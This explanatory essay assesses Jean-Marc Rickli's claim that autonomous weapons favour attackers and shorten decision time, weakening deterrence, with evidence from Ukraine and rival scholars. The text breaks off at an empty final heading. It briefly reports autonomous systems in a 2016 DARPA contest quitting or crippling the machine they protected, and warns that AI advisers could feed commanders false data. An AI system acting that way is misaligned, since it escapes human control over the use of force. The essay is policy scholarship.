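# Jean-Marc Rickli on autonomous weapons, offence dominance and strategic stability

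## Rickli's argument and the terms it uses

Jean-Marc Rickli is a Swiss scholar of international security and head of global and emerging risks at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a training and research institute. Rickli argues that autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets on their own once switched on, help attackers more than defenders and leave leaders less time to decide. If this is right, the weapons weaken deterrence and make a crisis between armed rivals more likely to end in war. Most of the international debate about autonomous weapons concerns legal and ethical questions, such as whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian and whether it should ever decide to kill. Rickli asks how the weapons affect relations between states that fear one another, a question that would remain even if every autonomous weapon obeyed the laws of war.

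Rickli has a doctorate in international relations from Oxford and previously held posts as assistant professor at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi and at King's College London, according to his GCSP staff profile, *Dr Jean-Marc Rickli*. He also studied mechanical engineering, physics and mathematics, he told Sievers (2025) in *Keynote speech by Jean-Marc Rickli on artificial intelligence*. He represents the GCSP in the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons and co-chairs a working group on emerging security challenges in the NATO Partnership for Peace Consortium.

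### The 2015 talk

The earliest documented version of Rickli's argument is a talk in Geneva on 16 April 2015, at a meeting of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty restricts or bans arms that states consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, and since 2014 they have discussed what UN documents call lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. The 2015 meeting was the second on the subject. Its mandate, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) reproduces, covered discussion only. The chair, Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany, was to report to the treaty's members under his own responsibility.

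Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, counted 30 invited speakers and delegations from 90 countries. Wareham took part as coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a ban, but the report's list of speakers matches the programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015). Speakers spent most of the week on technology, human control, the laws of war and human rights, and raised strategic concerns only occasionally. China said in the opening debate that the weapons would upset the international strategic balance, and the United Kingdom asked the next day whether they might encourage arms races.

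A session on Thursday afternoon took up those worries. The opening speakers were Monika Chansoria of the Centre for Land Warfare Studies in Delhi, Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania, and Rickli, then at King's College London. Rickli's talk was called "Some Considerations of the Impact of LAWS on International Security", and its subtitle listed strategic stability, non-state actors and future prospects. Chertoff (2018), in *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation*, reports one part of the talk, in which Rickli warned that armed groups would find such weapons valuable and might use them for terrorism.

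The questions from the floor give some idea of the rest. China asked Rickli to say more about swarming, the use of many drones that act as a group. Austria asked for his views on offensive and defensive uses, and Greece asked whether a victim could trace an attack to whoever launched it. So participants were at least discussing the balance between attack and defence in 2015, though the later texts are much better evidence of Rickli's reasoning.

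### Later texts

Rickli came back to the subject often. The GCSP list of his publications and statements includes a talk on LAWS and strategic stability at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research in November 2015, and a 2017 chapter on the same theme in a volume from armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency. It also shows one later address to the CCW's governmental experts, on artificial intelligence and the defence industry, on 15 November 2017. Four texts followed that matter here:

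- *The Impact of Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability* (2018), a short article in the July–August issue of the magazine *UN Special*.
- *The destabilizing prospects of artificial intelligence for nuclear strategy, deterrence and stability* (2019), a chapter in a volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and Rickli's most detailed treatment of deterrence.
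- Rickli and Mantellassi's *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, a chapter written with the GCSP researcher Federico Mantellassi for the 2023 book *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation*.
- The interview with Sievers of September 2025, given before a cybersecurity trade fair.

Rickli's conclusion stayed much the same over the decade, but the technology behind it changed. In 2015 the focus was on autonomous weapons themselves. By 2019 Rickli thought that AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence without being built into any weapon, through software that advises commanders or helps to find an enemy's hidden missiles. In 2025 Rickli returned to conventional war and emphasised cost. Speaking to Sievers, Rickli compared masses of cheap drones with the expensive Patriot missiles that defenders fire at them, and said that the attackers clearly had the cost advantage.

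Rickli also gave defence more credit in the interview than in the 2019 chapter. He noted that Israel's Iron Dome air defence already uses AI, and he expected AI to improve cyber defence. Yet he still seemed to expect attacks to get through. He advised organisations to prioritise resilience, the ability to absorb an attack and keep working, over defence, because defenders cannot keep pace with attackers' innovation.

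### Autonomous weapons, deterrence and stability

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This wording comes from a 2012 Pentagon directive, which Altmann and Sauer quote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). Cuba, which wants a ban that the United States opposes, used nearly the same words at the 2015 meeting. UN Geneva's account of that meeting defined the weapon slightly differently, as a system that could identify and attack a target without human supervision.

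Those who agreed on the wording still disagreed about which weapons it covered. At a 2015 meeting, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that weapons able to select targets without human intervention already existed. Later that day, the British delegation said that autonomous weapons did not exist and might never exist. Chertoff calls Israel's Harpy semi-autonomous, although it circles over an area, searches for a target and attacks when it finds one.

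Rickli uses a strict definition of full autonomy. As late as September 2025 he said that no fully autonomous lethal weapon had yet appeared, although he had just described Ukrainian drones whose software takes over navigation when the link to the pilot fails. The difference between navigating without a pilot and choosing whom to strike matters for testing his argument, because evidence from today's wars comes largely from remotely piloted and partly autonomous systems. Anyone using that evidence has to show that it also applies to weapons with no human in the decision.

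The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending successfully with the available technology. Offence dominance means that attacking is easier or cheaper than defending. Rickli's 2019 chapter does not use the phrase "offence dominance", but the phrase fairly describes its claim that autonomy helps the attacker.

Deterrence means dissuading an attack, either by threatening retaliation (deterrence by punishment) or by making success unlikely (deterrence by denial). A weapon that can overwhelm air defences immediately weakens deterrence by denial. Deterrence by punishment, which matters most for nuclear powers, survives as long as the victim keeps enough forces to retaliate.

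Strategic stability means that rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for new arms. Crisis stability is the part that concerns striking first during a crisis. Rickli defines strategic stability more narrowly, as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up nuclear forces. He adds that it requires assurance and reassurance. A threat of retaliation restrains a rival only if that rival expects to be left alone when it holds back.

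The narrow definition fits a chapter on nuclear strategy but fits the 2015 talk less well, because the CCW deals with conventional arms. A shift in the conventional balance could make border wars more frequent without affecting nuclear stability in Rickli's sense. To connect the conventional balance to nuclear stability, he needs the further step supplied in the 2019 chapter, that conventional autonomous craft and AI-assisted surveillance might one day threaten the submarines and mobile launchers on which nuclear retaliation depends.

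### The security dilemma

The standard explanation of why weapons that favour attack would make war more likely, even if nobody wants one, comes from the theory of the security dilemma, a term that the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950. No authority above states guarantees their safety, so they arm. But the arms that make one state safer usually make its neighbours less safe, so the neighbours arm too. Two governments that want only to keep what they have can end up poorer and more frightened than before, or at war.

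The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article, "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma", that the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others, depending on whether offence or defence has the advantage and whether offensive arms can be told apart from defensive ones.

Jervis split the question of whether attack or defence has the advantage into two, one about money and one about timing. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on attacking forces. If it must spend more, no level of spending lets both states feel secure, and an arms race is hard to stop. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to attack or to wait. If attacking first is better, a state that suspects an attack has a reason to launch its own, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason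 to attack even sooner. Jervis's main example was 1914, when Europe's general staffs believed that a quick offensive would decide the war. They acted on that belief, and trenches and machine guns proved it wrong.

The other variable concerns what a state's arms reveal. If fortifications and short-range guns serve only for defence, a peaceful government can buy those and so show its intentions, while a rival's purchase of tanks gives warning. If the same equipment serves both purposes, every purchase looks like a possible preparation for attack. Jervis combined the two variables into four situations:

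| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | The most dangerous case: states arm against each other's precautions and fear a first strike | A security dilemma, but a milder one: states can protect themselves without threatening others much |
| **Offensive and defensive arms differ** | No security dilemma, but aggression may pay; peaceful states get some warning | The safest case |

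Rickli claims that autonomous weapons give attackers the advantage, which is one of the two conditions Jervis considers dangerous. The other is that offensive weapons can't be told apart from defensive ones, and autonomous weapons seem to meet that condition too. The software that lets a drone find and hit an incoming aircraft could be changed to let it hit a parked one, and no satellite would detect the change. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the 2015 meeting that examining a weapon's software or hardware should show whether it allows meaningful human control. But rivals rarely open their code to each other, and even a successful inspection would show only who controls the weapon, not whether its owner means to attack. If Rickli is right that attackers have the advantage, autonomous weapons belong in the most dangerous of Jervis's four cases.

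Jervis treated nuclear weapons separately. No state can shield its cities from them, so defence in the ordinary sense fails. But if each side can retaliate after a first strike, attacking makes no sense, and the effect is much the same as if defence were strong. A technology that endangers retaliatory forces therefore works like a shift towards offence, even if it is never used against a city or an army. The 2019 chapter does not cite Jervis, but this reasoning connects the concern raised there about submarines and missile launchers with the more general one about attack and defence.

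### The argument in numbered form

Rickli nowhere sets the argument out as a list. Put together from his texts, it runs as follows:

1. Autonomy makes attack cheaper and more effective relative to defence.
2. Machine speed, in weapons and in the systems that advise commanders, shortens the time in which people can judge a threat and decide on a response.
3. When attack has the advantage and time is short, a state gains by striking first and risks heavy losses by waiting.
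4. Deterrence and crisis stability depend on neither side expecting such a gain.
5. Therefore autonomous weapons weaken deterrence and crisis stability.

Premise 4 is close to a definition, so the argument depends mainly on the first three. For premise 1, Rickli argues that AI makes attacks easier in terms of resources, manpower and psychological distance, as well as more precise and harder to attribute. The 2025 comparison of drones and Patriots adds the cost of defence. For premise 2, Rickli's 2019 chapter contrasts algorithms that work in milliseconds with the roughly 30 minutes that leaders are thought to have to respond to a nuclear attack. He expects AI advisers and hypersonic missiles together to shorten that time drastically.

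Premise 3 has the least support. Rickli argues for it in the nuclear case, where the ability to find and destroy an enemy's missiles would remove the threat of retaliation and so invite a first strike. The general version, for any rivals armed with autonomous weapons, extends that reasoning but does not follow from premise 1 alone, because Jervis's two questions can have different answers. If both sides own thousands of cheap drones, scattered across the country in sheds and trucks, attack may cost far less than defence, yet whoever strikes first cannot destroy the other's drones and must expect to be attacked in return. Such a war would harm both sides, and neither would have much reason to strike first. Short decision times create a serious danger of mistaken responses, but they give a side reason to strike first only when it could lose its means of retaliating by waiting.

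Rickli partly avoids this difficulty by arguing, following Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that the effect of AI on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can do. On that reading, premise 1 need not be true as long as governments act as if it were, as the general staffs did in 1914. This makes the argument harder to refute with evidence from the battlefield. It also suggests a remedy that requires no change in the weapons, which is for nuclear powers to communicate clearly and accurately about what their AI can do. In 2019 Rickli urged them to make this their highest priority.

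## Do autonomous weapons favour the attacker?

Rickli first argued from cost that autonomous weapons favour the attacker. In his chapter in SIPRI's *The impact of AI on strategic stability and nuclear risk* (2019), he observed that new technologies are expensive to develop but fall steeply in price once firms sell them commercially. Software can become cheap even faster, because copying a finished algorithm costs almost nothing. Armed groups can therefore obtain weapons that only states once had. Rickli expected this to lead to more attackers and more attacks, and cited the 2017 battle of Mosul as an early case. Islamic State fighters there mounted 40-millimetre grenades on drones and killed up to 30 Iraqi soldiers in one week.

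Cheaper attacks do not by themselves give attackers the advantage, because defenders can buy the same software at the same price. The saving has to be larger for the attacker than for the defender. Rickli's later texts suggest two ways this could happen. *The War in Ukraine* (Rickli and Mantellassi, 2024) describes the use of Shahed 136 drones in numbers large enough to saturate air defences. These drones are slow, Iranian-designed craft that explode on impact. In the 2025 interview, Rickli emphasised that stopping a cheap drone can cost far more than launching one.

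Rickli's points about manpower and psychological distance also suggest a separate argument. If an attack needs fewer people and feels more remote to them, governments may start wars more readily, whether or not autonomous weapons favour the attacker once fighting begins.

### Swarms and saturation

In 2015, China's delegate asked Rickli about swarming, which the delegate took to mean massive use of weapons "like insects in a swarm" against a country or a city. Wareham records no answer from Rickli to this question or to Austria's question about offensive and defensive uses.

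In a true swarm, the drones communicate with one another and change their behaviour accordingly. A hundred Shaheds flying preset routes are a salvo rather than a swarm, though a large salvo can still saturate a defence. In 2024 Rickli and Mantellassi judged that true swarming was not yet achievable.

Suppose a defence has time to engage 60 drones, once each, and stops 90 per cent of them. These figures are illustrative and are not Rickli's.

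| Drones sent | Drones the defence can engage | Shot down | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| 100 | 60 | 54 | 46 |
| 100 | 150 | 90 | 10 |

If N drones arrive and the defence can engage C of them, stopping a share p of those it engages, then N − p × min(N, C) drones get through, where min(N, C) is the smaller of N and C. If p is 0.9, ten extra drones add one hit while the defence is below capacity, but ten hits once it is at capacity. A defence can therefore perform very well against small raids and fail badly against a large one, even with weapons and crews of the same quality.

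The last row shows that the result depends on the defender's capacity as well as on the weapon. A defence that can engage 150 drones has 50 engagements left after firing once at each of 100. If it fires again at the ten it missed, and the second shots work as well as the first, only one drone gets through.

Autonomy can raise both N and C. An attacker no longer needs a pilot for every drone, and coordinated drones can arrive together from several directions, leaving the defence less time for each. But the defence can also use software to track incoming drones and assign a gun or missile to each faster than a crew can. According to *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, large numbers of simple systems cause difficulty for forces that lack mass of their own, and many autonomous systems are offensive, but air defences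 are often autonomous too.

Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on drone swarms, emphasises the defensive uses more. He writes in *Swords and Shields* that autonomous weapons have so far been used mostly for tactical defence, as with the rapid-fire guns that protect ships from missiles and the systems that protect tanks from rockets. But he adds that a weapon used defensively in an engagement can still serve an offensive war, as when a gun protects an invading army's tanks. The number of autonomous weapons that shoot down incoming fire therefore doesn't show whether such weapons favour the attacker or the defender.

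### Cheaper defences and unreliable attackers

Kallenborn gives two reasons why the defender might do better. Defensive weapons can be cheaper because they need no mobility and can be built for terrain the defender already knows. The defender can also alter the surroundings to confuse an attacker's software, which depends heavily on its training data. Russia's Uran-9 unmanned combat vehicle shows how poorly a machine can perform in unfamiliar conditions. In Syria it struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away, and its sensors and weapons were useless while it moved.

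The best reply to the first point is that a weapon that cannot move must already be in the right place. An attacker can send every drone at one power station, while the defender has to protect all of them, so the defender may spend what it saves on engines on extra weapons. The reply to the second is that many targets do not move. A drone needs good machine vision to find a half-hidden tank in fog, but very little to reach a transformer whose coordinates are on a map. Unreliable software therefore hinders attacks on soldiers in the field more than attacks on cities and airfields.

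King's *Robot Wars* (2024) argues that scholars overestimate what autonomous drone swarms can do. Defenders can jam the links that hold a swarm together, or use a burst of high-power microwaves to disable the electronics of several drones at once. Designers can give each drone enough autonomy to continue alone, but drones that cannot communicate lose much of the advantage of operating as a swarm.

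*Counter-Swarm* (2015), which the Center for a New American Security published two weeks before the Geneva meeting, took the threat more seriously. It argued that cheap swarms would be widely available because commercial firms drive much of the technology, and that states and armed groups with few expensive weapons to protect might adopt them faster than the United States. This supports Rickli's claim that the technology will spread, but gives less support to his claim that it favours attackers, because weaker parties are often the defenders. Ukraine, for example, turned to drones partly because Russia could fire up to five times as many artillery shells.

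### What happens when both sides build more

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then researchers at Oxford, asked in a 2019 article, "How does the offense-defense balance scale?", what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. They treated an attack's chance of success as depending on both sides' investments. In their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, increasing both investments favoured the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high. They called this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

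On a front line, the attacker chooses where to strike and the defender has to guard everywhere, so the attacker can find gaps while both armies are small. Those gaps close once the defender has enough troops to hold the whole line. The attacker cannot fully compensate by massing at one point, because only so many troops fit into one stretch of ground.

Drone swarms might show the same pattern, since software that lets one operator run many drones has much the same effect as a large increase in both sides' budgets. In an invented example, a defender spreads interceptor drones evenly over ten cities, the attacker sends all its drones at one, and no more than 50 attacking drones can operate over a city at once.

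- With 10 drones on each side, 10 attackers meet 1 interceptor, a surplus of 9.
- With 50 on each side, 50 attackers meet 5 interceptors, a surplus of 45.
- With 500 on each side, the attacker can still use only 50 at a time, and they meet 50 interceptors.

The attacker could send further waves, but the defender would then have time to bring interceptors from the other cities.

This is probably the most serious theoretical objection to Rickli's first premise, because it accepts that swarms help attackers at first but denies that the advantage must last. Its weak point is the limit on crowding. Troops need roads and ground, but autonomous drones need only airspace and may not even need a radio channel each, so the limit could lie well beyond the number either side can afford to build. Rickli could also reply that even a temporary advantage is dangerous, because the defender may take years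 to recover and a war could start before then. The model also assumes that both sides keep growing together, and a defender that falls behind stays in the stage that favours attack.

### The cost of stopping a drone

A Shahed costs roughly $20,000 to $50,000 by published estimates, and a Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million. A defender who fires one Patriot at each drone spends 80 to 200 times as much as the attacker. That exchange clearly favours the attacker on the first of Jervis's questions, which is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar of a rival's attacking forces. Herdy and Cederholm describe the same asymmetry between Shahed-type drones and expensive defences in *Interceptordrönarens plats i det skiktade luftförsvaret av Sverige*, a 2026 article on Swedish air defence.

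However, the comparison uses one of the most expensive ways to stop a drone. Herdy and Cederholm examine interceptor drones as one layer of a defence, which would leave the costly missiles for targets that need them. Ukraine began using such interceptors widely in 2025, at a few thousand dollars each. If one costs $3,000 and succeeds one time in three (an assumed rate), destroying a Shahed costs the defender about $9,000 on average, less than half the lowest estimate of the Shahed's price. The attacker's cost advantage over Patriots therefore does not necessarily hold against other defences.

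Some of the software for these interceptors comes directly from attack drones. Lorenz Meier, chief executive of the drone-software company Auterion, told Biggs (2026), in *Auterion's CEO on drone warfare, interceptors, and the operating system for autonomy*, that the company was adapting work on strike drones in Ukraine to stop incoming drones and eventually swarms. His account is good evidence that defenders can quickly adopt technical advances made for attack, though it is poor evidence of how well the product works, because he sells it.

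The attacker can also adapt by using faster drones, decoys or routes that avoid the interceptors. Rickli and Mantellassi expected this competition to make drones more expensive, because surviving jamming and other countermeasures would require better electronics. They also expected it to encourage autonomy, since a drone that flies itself can keep going when jamming cuts the link to its pilot. Autonomy might then become standard as the price advantage that Rickli emphasises begins to shrink.

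For large aircraft, the savings come from not having to train pilots. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist, wrote in another chapter of the SIPRI volume that Britain had about 145 Typhoon combat aircraft but only around 55 generally available for front-line use. Some of the rest trained new pilots, and air forces need two or three squadrons for each one ready to fight. Autonomous aircraft would need no such reserve, so a fleet of the same size could put far more combat power into the air. A state could also replace its losses as fast as its factories could build aircraft, without spending years training new crews.

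Bronk thought that such aircraft would increase a state's options for both attack and defence. He was more concerned about China, Russia, North Korea and Pakistan, which rely on ground-based air defences to protect their most important sites. If autonomous aircraft could destroy those defences, the balance in the air would shift towards attack. Bronk's claim is narrower than Rickli's and easier to defend, because he specifies the weapon, the target and the states at risk.

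### Fewer soldiers at risk

At the Geneva session where Rickli spoke, Pakistan said that autonomous weapons would encourage going to war. Palestine had said earlier that day that they would foster wars by making them easier. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) explain that a government that replaces soldiers with machines loses fewer people at the start of an offensive war, and so suffers less political damage for starting it.

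This could be true even if autonomous weapons gave attackers no military advantage. A government with no better chance of winning might still start a war because fewer of its own people would die if it lost. The argument supports Rickli's conclusion that war becomes more likely, but gives little support to his premise that attack becomes more effective. Autonomous weapons could also reduce the defender's casualties in an invasion. A potential attacker who expected the defender's machines to fight on for months would have less reason to hope for a quick surrender.

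How much the threshold falls depends on whether the fighting stays between machines. Both armies in Ukraine used huge numbers of drones, but this did not spare their soldiers. Rickli and Mantellassi put casualties at between 200 and 900 a day in early 2024 and expected both countries to need new rounds of mobilisation. The argument for a lower threshold is stronger for a single strike or a short campaign against an enemy that cannot reply in kind. Bronk suggested that rivals might shoot down an uncrewed aircraft more readily than a crewed one, although the incident would be slightly less likely to escalate because nobody had died.

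### Evidence from Ukraine and other drone wars

Most of the drones in these wars are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here. The small first-person-view (FPV) drones that both armies fly into vehicles and trenches usually have a human pilot who watches a camera feed. According to Rickli and Mantellassi, the success rate of a flight varies from 10 to 80 per cent with the pilot's skill. A basic Shahed has no pilot, but it flies to coordinates that people chose beforehand, so it does not select its own target either.

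A few systems come closer to autonomy. Ukraine's Saker Scout can find, identify and attack 64 types of Russian military object, and operators have reportedly let it do so alone when jamming cut their connection. A new version of Russia's Lancet drone can reportedly swarm and choose targets. Neither case shows how large numbers of autonomous weapons would affect a war. The evidence so far concerns cheap, numerous drones and bears only indirectly on autonomy.

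The record on striking targets is mixed. Swissinfo reports that Thomas Rothacher, deputy chief of armaments at Switzerland's armasuisse, has said there is no effective defence system against drones. Results from 2025 suggest that this is too pessimistic. On the night of 6–7 September, Russia launched 810 drones and decoys at Ukraine, then the largest such raid of the war. Ukraine's air force said it shot down or jammed 747 of them, about 92 per cent, and counted 54 drone strikes. The Israeli military reported stopping more than 99 per cent of roughly 1,000 drones in the June war with Iran.

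Both sets of figures come from the defenders, who have reason to overstate their success. Ukraine's figures also include decoys, so they do not give the success rate for armed drones alone. But if they are even roughly right, 810 drones and decoys in one night did not saturate Ukraine's defences in the way the second row of the table describes. Israel's defence was easier because Iran launched its drones over the twelve days of the war, the drones took hours to arrive, and Israel had fighter aircraft and allies to help. Ukraine had less warning, and the 54 strikes on Ukraine show that a 92 per cent success rate can still leave a lot of damage.

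At sea, Ukraine did better as the attacker. It had no working navy, but its explosive-laden drone boats, together with missiles, had reportedly destroyed 40 per cent of the tonnage of Russia's Black Sea fleet by early 2024. In the air, Ukraine's early success did not last. Its Turkish-made TB2 drones destroyed Russian vehicles and air defences in the first weeks of the invasion, when Russian columns moved without proper cover. Once Russia had organised its air defences, Ukraine began losing the slow TB2s, which cost $2 million to $10 million each. Russian jamming also improved, and by early 2024 Ukraine was losing an estimated 90 per cent of the drones it used.

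The evidence on taking ground, however, goes against Rickli's premise. In September 2022 Ukraine very quickly recaptured about 6,000 square kilometres around Kharkiv. As drones multiplied, attacks on that scale disappeared. In all of 2025 Russia gained roughly 5,000 square kilometres, less than 1 per cent of Ukraine, according to estimates based on maps from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington. Rickli himself, writing with Mantellassi, explained part of the change by noting that drones supplied 86 per cent of the targets that Ukrainian forces identified, which made it hard for either army to gather troops for an assault without being seen. They concluded that drones had helped to freeze the front and could not seize or hold terrain.

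Rickli and Mantellassi blame the failure of Ukraine's 2023 offensive on poor training and forces spread over three axes, as well as drones. Neither side controlled the air, and minefields and artillery would have slowed an attack even without drones. Still, a war with more drones than any before it has looked more like the static fighting of 1916 than a war in which attack dominates.

Greater autonomy may reinforce this pattern. Meier, whose company's software was beginning to automate swarm strikes at the front, told The National (*Ukraine's drone war ignites European production drive*, 2026) that the added density makes it "even harder to attack". He described drones as a powerful defensive weapon that cannot easily seize territory but stops assaults more and more efficiently. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his account fits what Rickli and Mantellassi found two years earlier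 with mostly piloted drones.

The case that best fits Rickli's premise relied on surprise rather than saturation. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones at parked aircraft from trucks secretly driven close to Russian air bases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. US officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit, of which around ten were destroyed. The defence had almost no capacity to respond, so a modest number of cheap drones was enough. The raid took no territory, but the aircraft it damaged included long-range bombers of a type that can carry nuclear weapons.

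## Speed, deterrence and the incentive to strike first

Ukraine's raid on Russian bomber bases also bears on Rickli's other premises about decision time and the incentive to strike first. Russia lost aircraft before anyone could order a response. It kept its submarines and missile launchers, so it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rickli worries about a crisis in which a government fears losing those forces too and has only minutes to decide.

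Because machines act faster than people can deliberate, such a government may hand more decisions to machines or plan to strike earlier. A false alarm, or an unforeseen interaction between two automated systems, could then start a war that neither government wanted.

### When striking first looks rational

In 1960 the American strategist Thomas Schelling called this danger the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Suppose a government thinks its rival will attack with probability p. If it strikes first, it loses S in the war that follows. If it waits, it loses W if the attack comes and nothing if it doesn't. Striking first then looks better when p × W is greater than S, or equivalently when p is greater than S/W. The figures below are illustrative.

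| What a first strike achieves | Loss if it strikes first (S) | Loss if it waits and the rival attacks (W) | Striking first looks better when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the rival can retaliate in full | 100 | 100 | No probability is high enough |
| Halves the loss | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Destroys most of the rival's weapons | 10 | 100 | 10% |

A government with a weapon that can destroy most of a rival's missiles needs less fear of an attack before striking first seems worthwhile, and a bad crisis could easily produce that much fear. Speed matters because it affects how well a government can judge whether an attack is coming. A government with half an hour can check an alarm and perhaps dismiss it, but one with two minutes has to act on its first estimate. If it trusts its submarines to survive, though, it can wait even when it has no time to check.

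### Threats to nuclear retaliation

In his SIPRI chapter, Rickli argues that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence in the short term mainly by threatening second-strike forces. He notes that during the Cold War, before submarines carried nuclear missiles, an attacker could in theory destroy all of an opponent's bombers and missile silos at once. Submarines made deterrence stable because only a submarine's commander knows where it is.

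AI could make submarines easier to find and follow by combining data from many kinds of sensor and by guiding uncrewed underwater vehicles that chase them. The same methods could locate mobile missiles carried on trucks. Rickli says the technology for tracking submarines is not yet mature. He notes that the submarines' safety was already in doubt, and cites a 2017 study that found Britain's Trident submarines vulnerable to hacking.

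Michael Horowitz, who spoke in the same Geneva session as Rickli, doubts that tracking will become good enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he argues that an attacker has to find every missile truck in a large country, keep track of them all, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they drive away. Underwater drones would struggle to follow a submarine in real time because they are small, carry little power and communicate poorly through seawater.

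Having to destroy everything makes the attacker's task harder still. If a country has 20 launchers and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. At 99 per cent per launcher, it is about 82 per cent. These figures assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently. The attacks would not be independent if one network tracked all the launchers, because a single fault in it could save them all. Neither side could be sure beforehand whether the network would work.

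Rickli's best reply is that governments act on their fears. Vladimir Putin claimed in March 2018 that Russia had uncrewed underwater vehicles that nothing in the world could withstand, and outsiders could only guess how well they worked. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), experts whom RAND convened that year similarly worried that faster intelligence analysis could convince countries that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable, whether or not anyone planned to attack them.

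Conventional weapons can cause the same fear. In the chapter before Rickli's in the SIPRI volume, the German political scientist Frank Sauer gives the example of Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American ship that has sailed to Hawaii and back autonomously. A ship that can follow submarines could pressure a rival to use its nuclear missiles before it loses them. Russia had long reserved the right to answer a serious non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, and the United States took a similar position in 2018.

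Horowitz agrees with Rickli that second-strike forces matter most. He expects countries that doubt their own to take more risks with AI than countries that trust theirs. If he is right, AI is most likely to cause trouble among nuclear powers with small or exposed arsenals, and Rickli's claim about deterrence is too broad.

### Delegation and false alarms

Governments have good reasons to keep people in charge of force, but competition could weaken those reasons. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events moved faster than human reactions. He conceded that it might have to reconsider if a rival were more willing to delegate. Jamming creates similar pressure, and Bronk argues in the SIPRI volume that pilotless combat aircraft for a major war must be able to choose and attack targets without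 a data link. A person could still approve attacks whenever the link worked.

Rickli thinks a faulty algorithm is unlikely to launch nuclear weapons by itself, because states want people to keep making that decision. He thinks an algorithm is far more likely to give those people false information. An officer often cannot trace how a machine-learning system reached its conclusion, and the system may reproduce errors in its training data. An enemy could also feed it forged data.

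Rickli illustrates unexpected behaviour with a 2016 hacking contest between autonomous systems, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. One system stopped competing halfway through. Another repaired some damage but, in doing so, crippled the machine it was meant to protect.

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. This is the best-known case of human judgement correcting a machine. Horowitz points out that a modern AI warning system would have to learn from simulated attacks because there have been so few real ones. A future officer might also be less sceptical than Petrov because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and stop looking for its mistakes.

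### Altmann and Sauer's Cold War lessons

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Sauer and the physicist Jürgen Altmann draw on several such false alarms, including one caused by sunlight reflected off clouds and another by a training tape loaded by accident. People had time to check because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Two swarms facing each other at close range would leave no time for that. Their software would have to trigger evasion or return fire within a split second of an apparent attack, and it might misclassify a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame.

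Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody could test such an encounter in advance or foresee all its possible outcomes. They compare it with what happened on Amazon in April 2011, when two sellers' pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, so each round multiplied the price by about 1.27. A book that started at $100 would pass $23 million after 52 rounds.

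The same arithmetic gives a rough model of escalation. If one side's software answers each attack with *a* times as much force, and the other's with *b* times as much, each exchange multiplies the force by *a* × *b*. The fighting dies down if *a* × *b* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The Amazon price soared even though one seller always undercut the other, and slight restraint by one army would likewise fail to stop the escalation if the other reacted strongly enough.

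Stock exchanges have learned to deal with runaway software. When automated trading helped cause a sudden crash in New York on 6 May 2010, safeguards halted the trading. No authority could suspend a fight between two armies this way. Each army can still limit its own software, for instance by letting it evade but requiring a person's approval before it fires. The bookseller comparison shows that runaway interaction is possible, but is weak evidence of how likely such interaction is between weapons whose designers know about the danger.

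Altmann and Sauer share Rickli's conclusion and his concern about submarines, but they focus more on how weapons interact than on the advice machines give leaders. They also think autonomous weapons would encourage deliberate surprise attacks, because swarms would be cheap and hard to stop, and would keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger. Even small drones could damage the antennas, sensors and air intakes that nuclear forces depend on.

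They make an exception for wars in which only one side has autonomous weapons, because swarms can cause escalation by interacting only if both sides have them. Both men belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns for a ban. Its representative made a similar argument in reply to China on the day Rickli spoke. Asaro (2015) said in *ICRAC second statement on Overarching Issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting* that autonomous weapons would allow new kinds of mass attack on strategic sites and raise the risk of pre-emptive attacks, including nuclear ones.

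### Horowitz on speed and restraint

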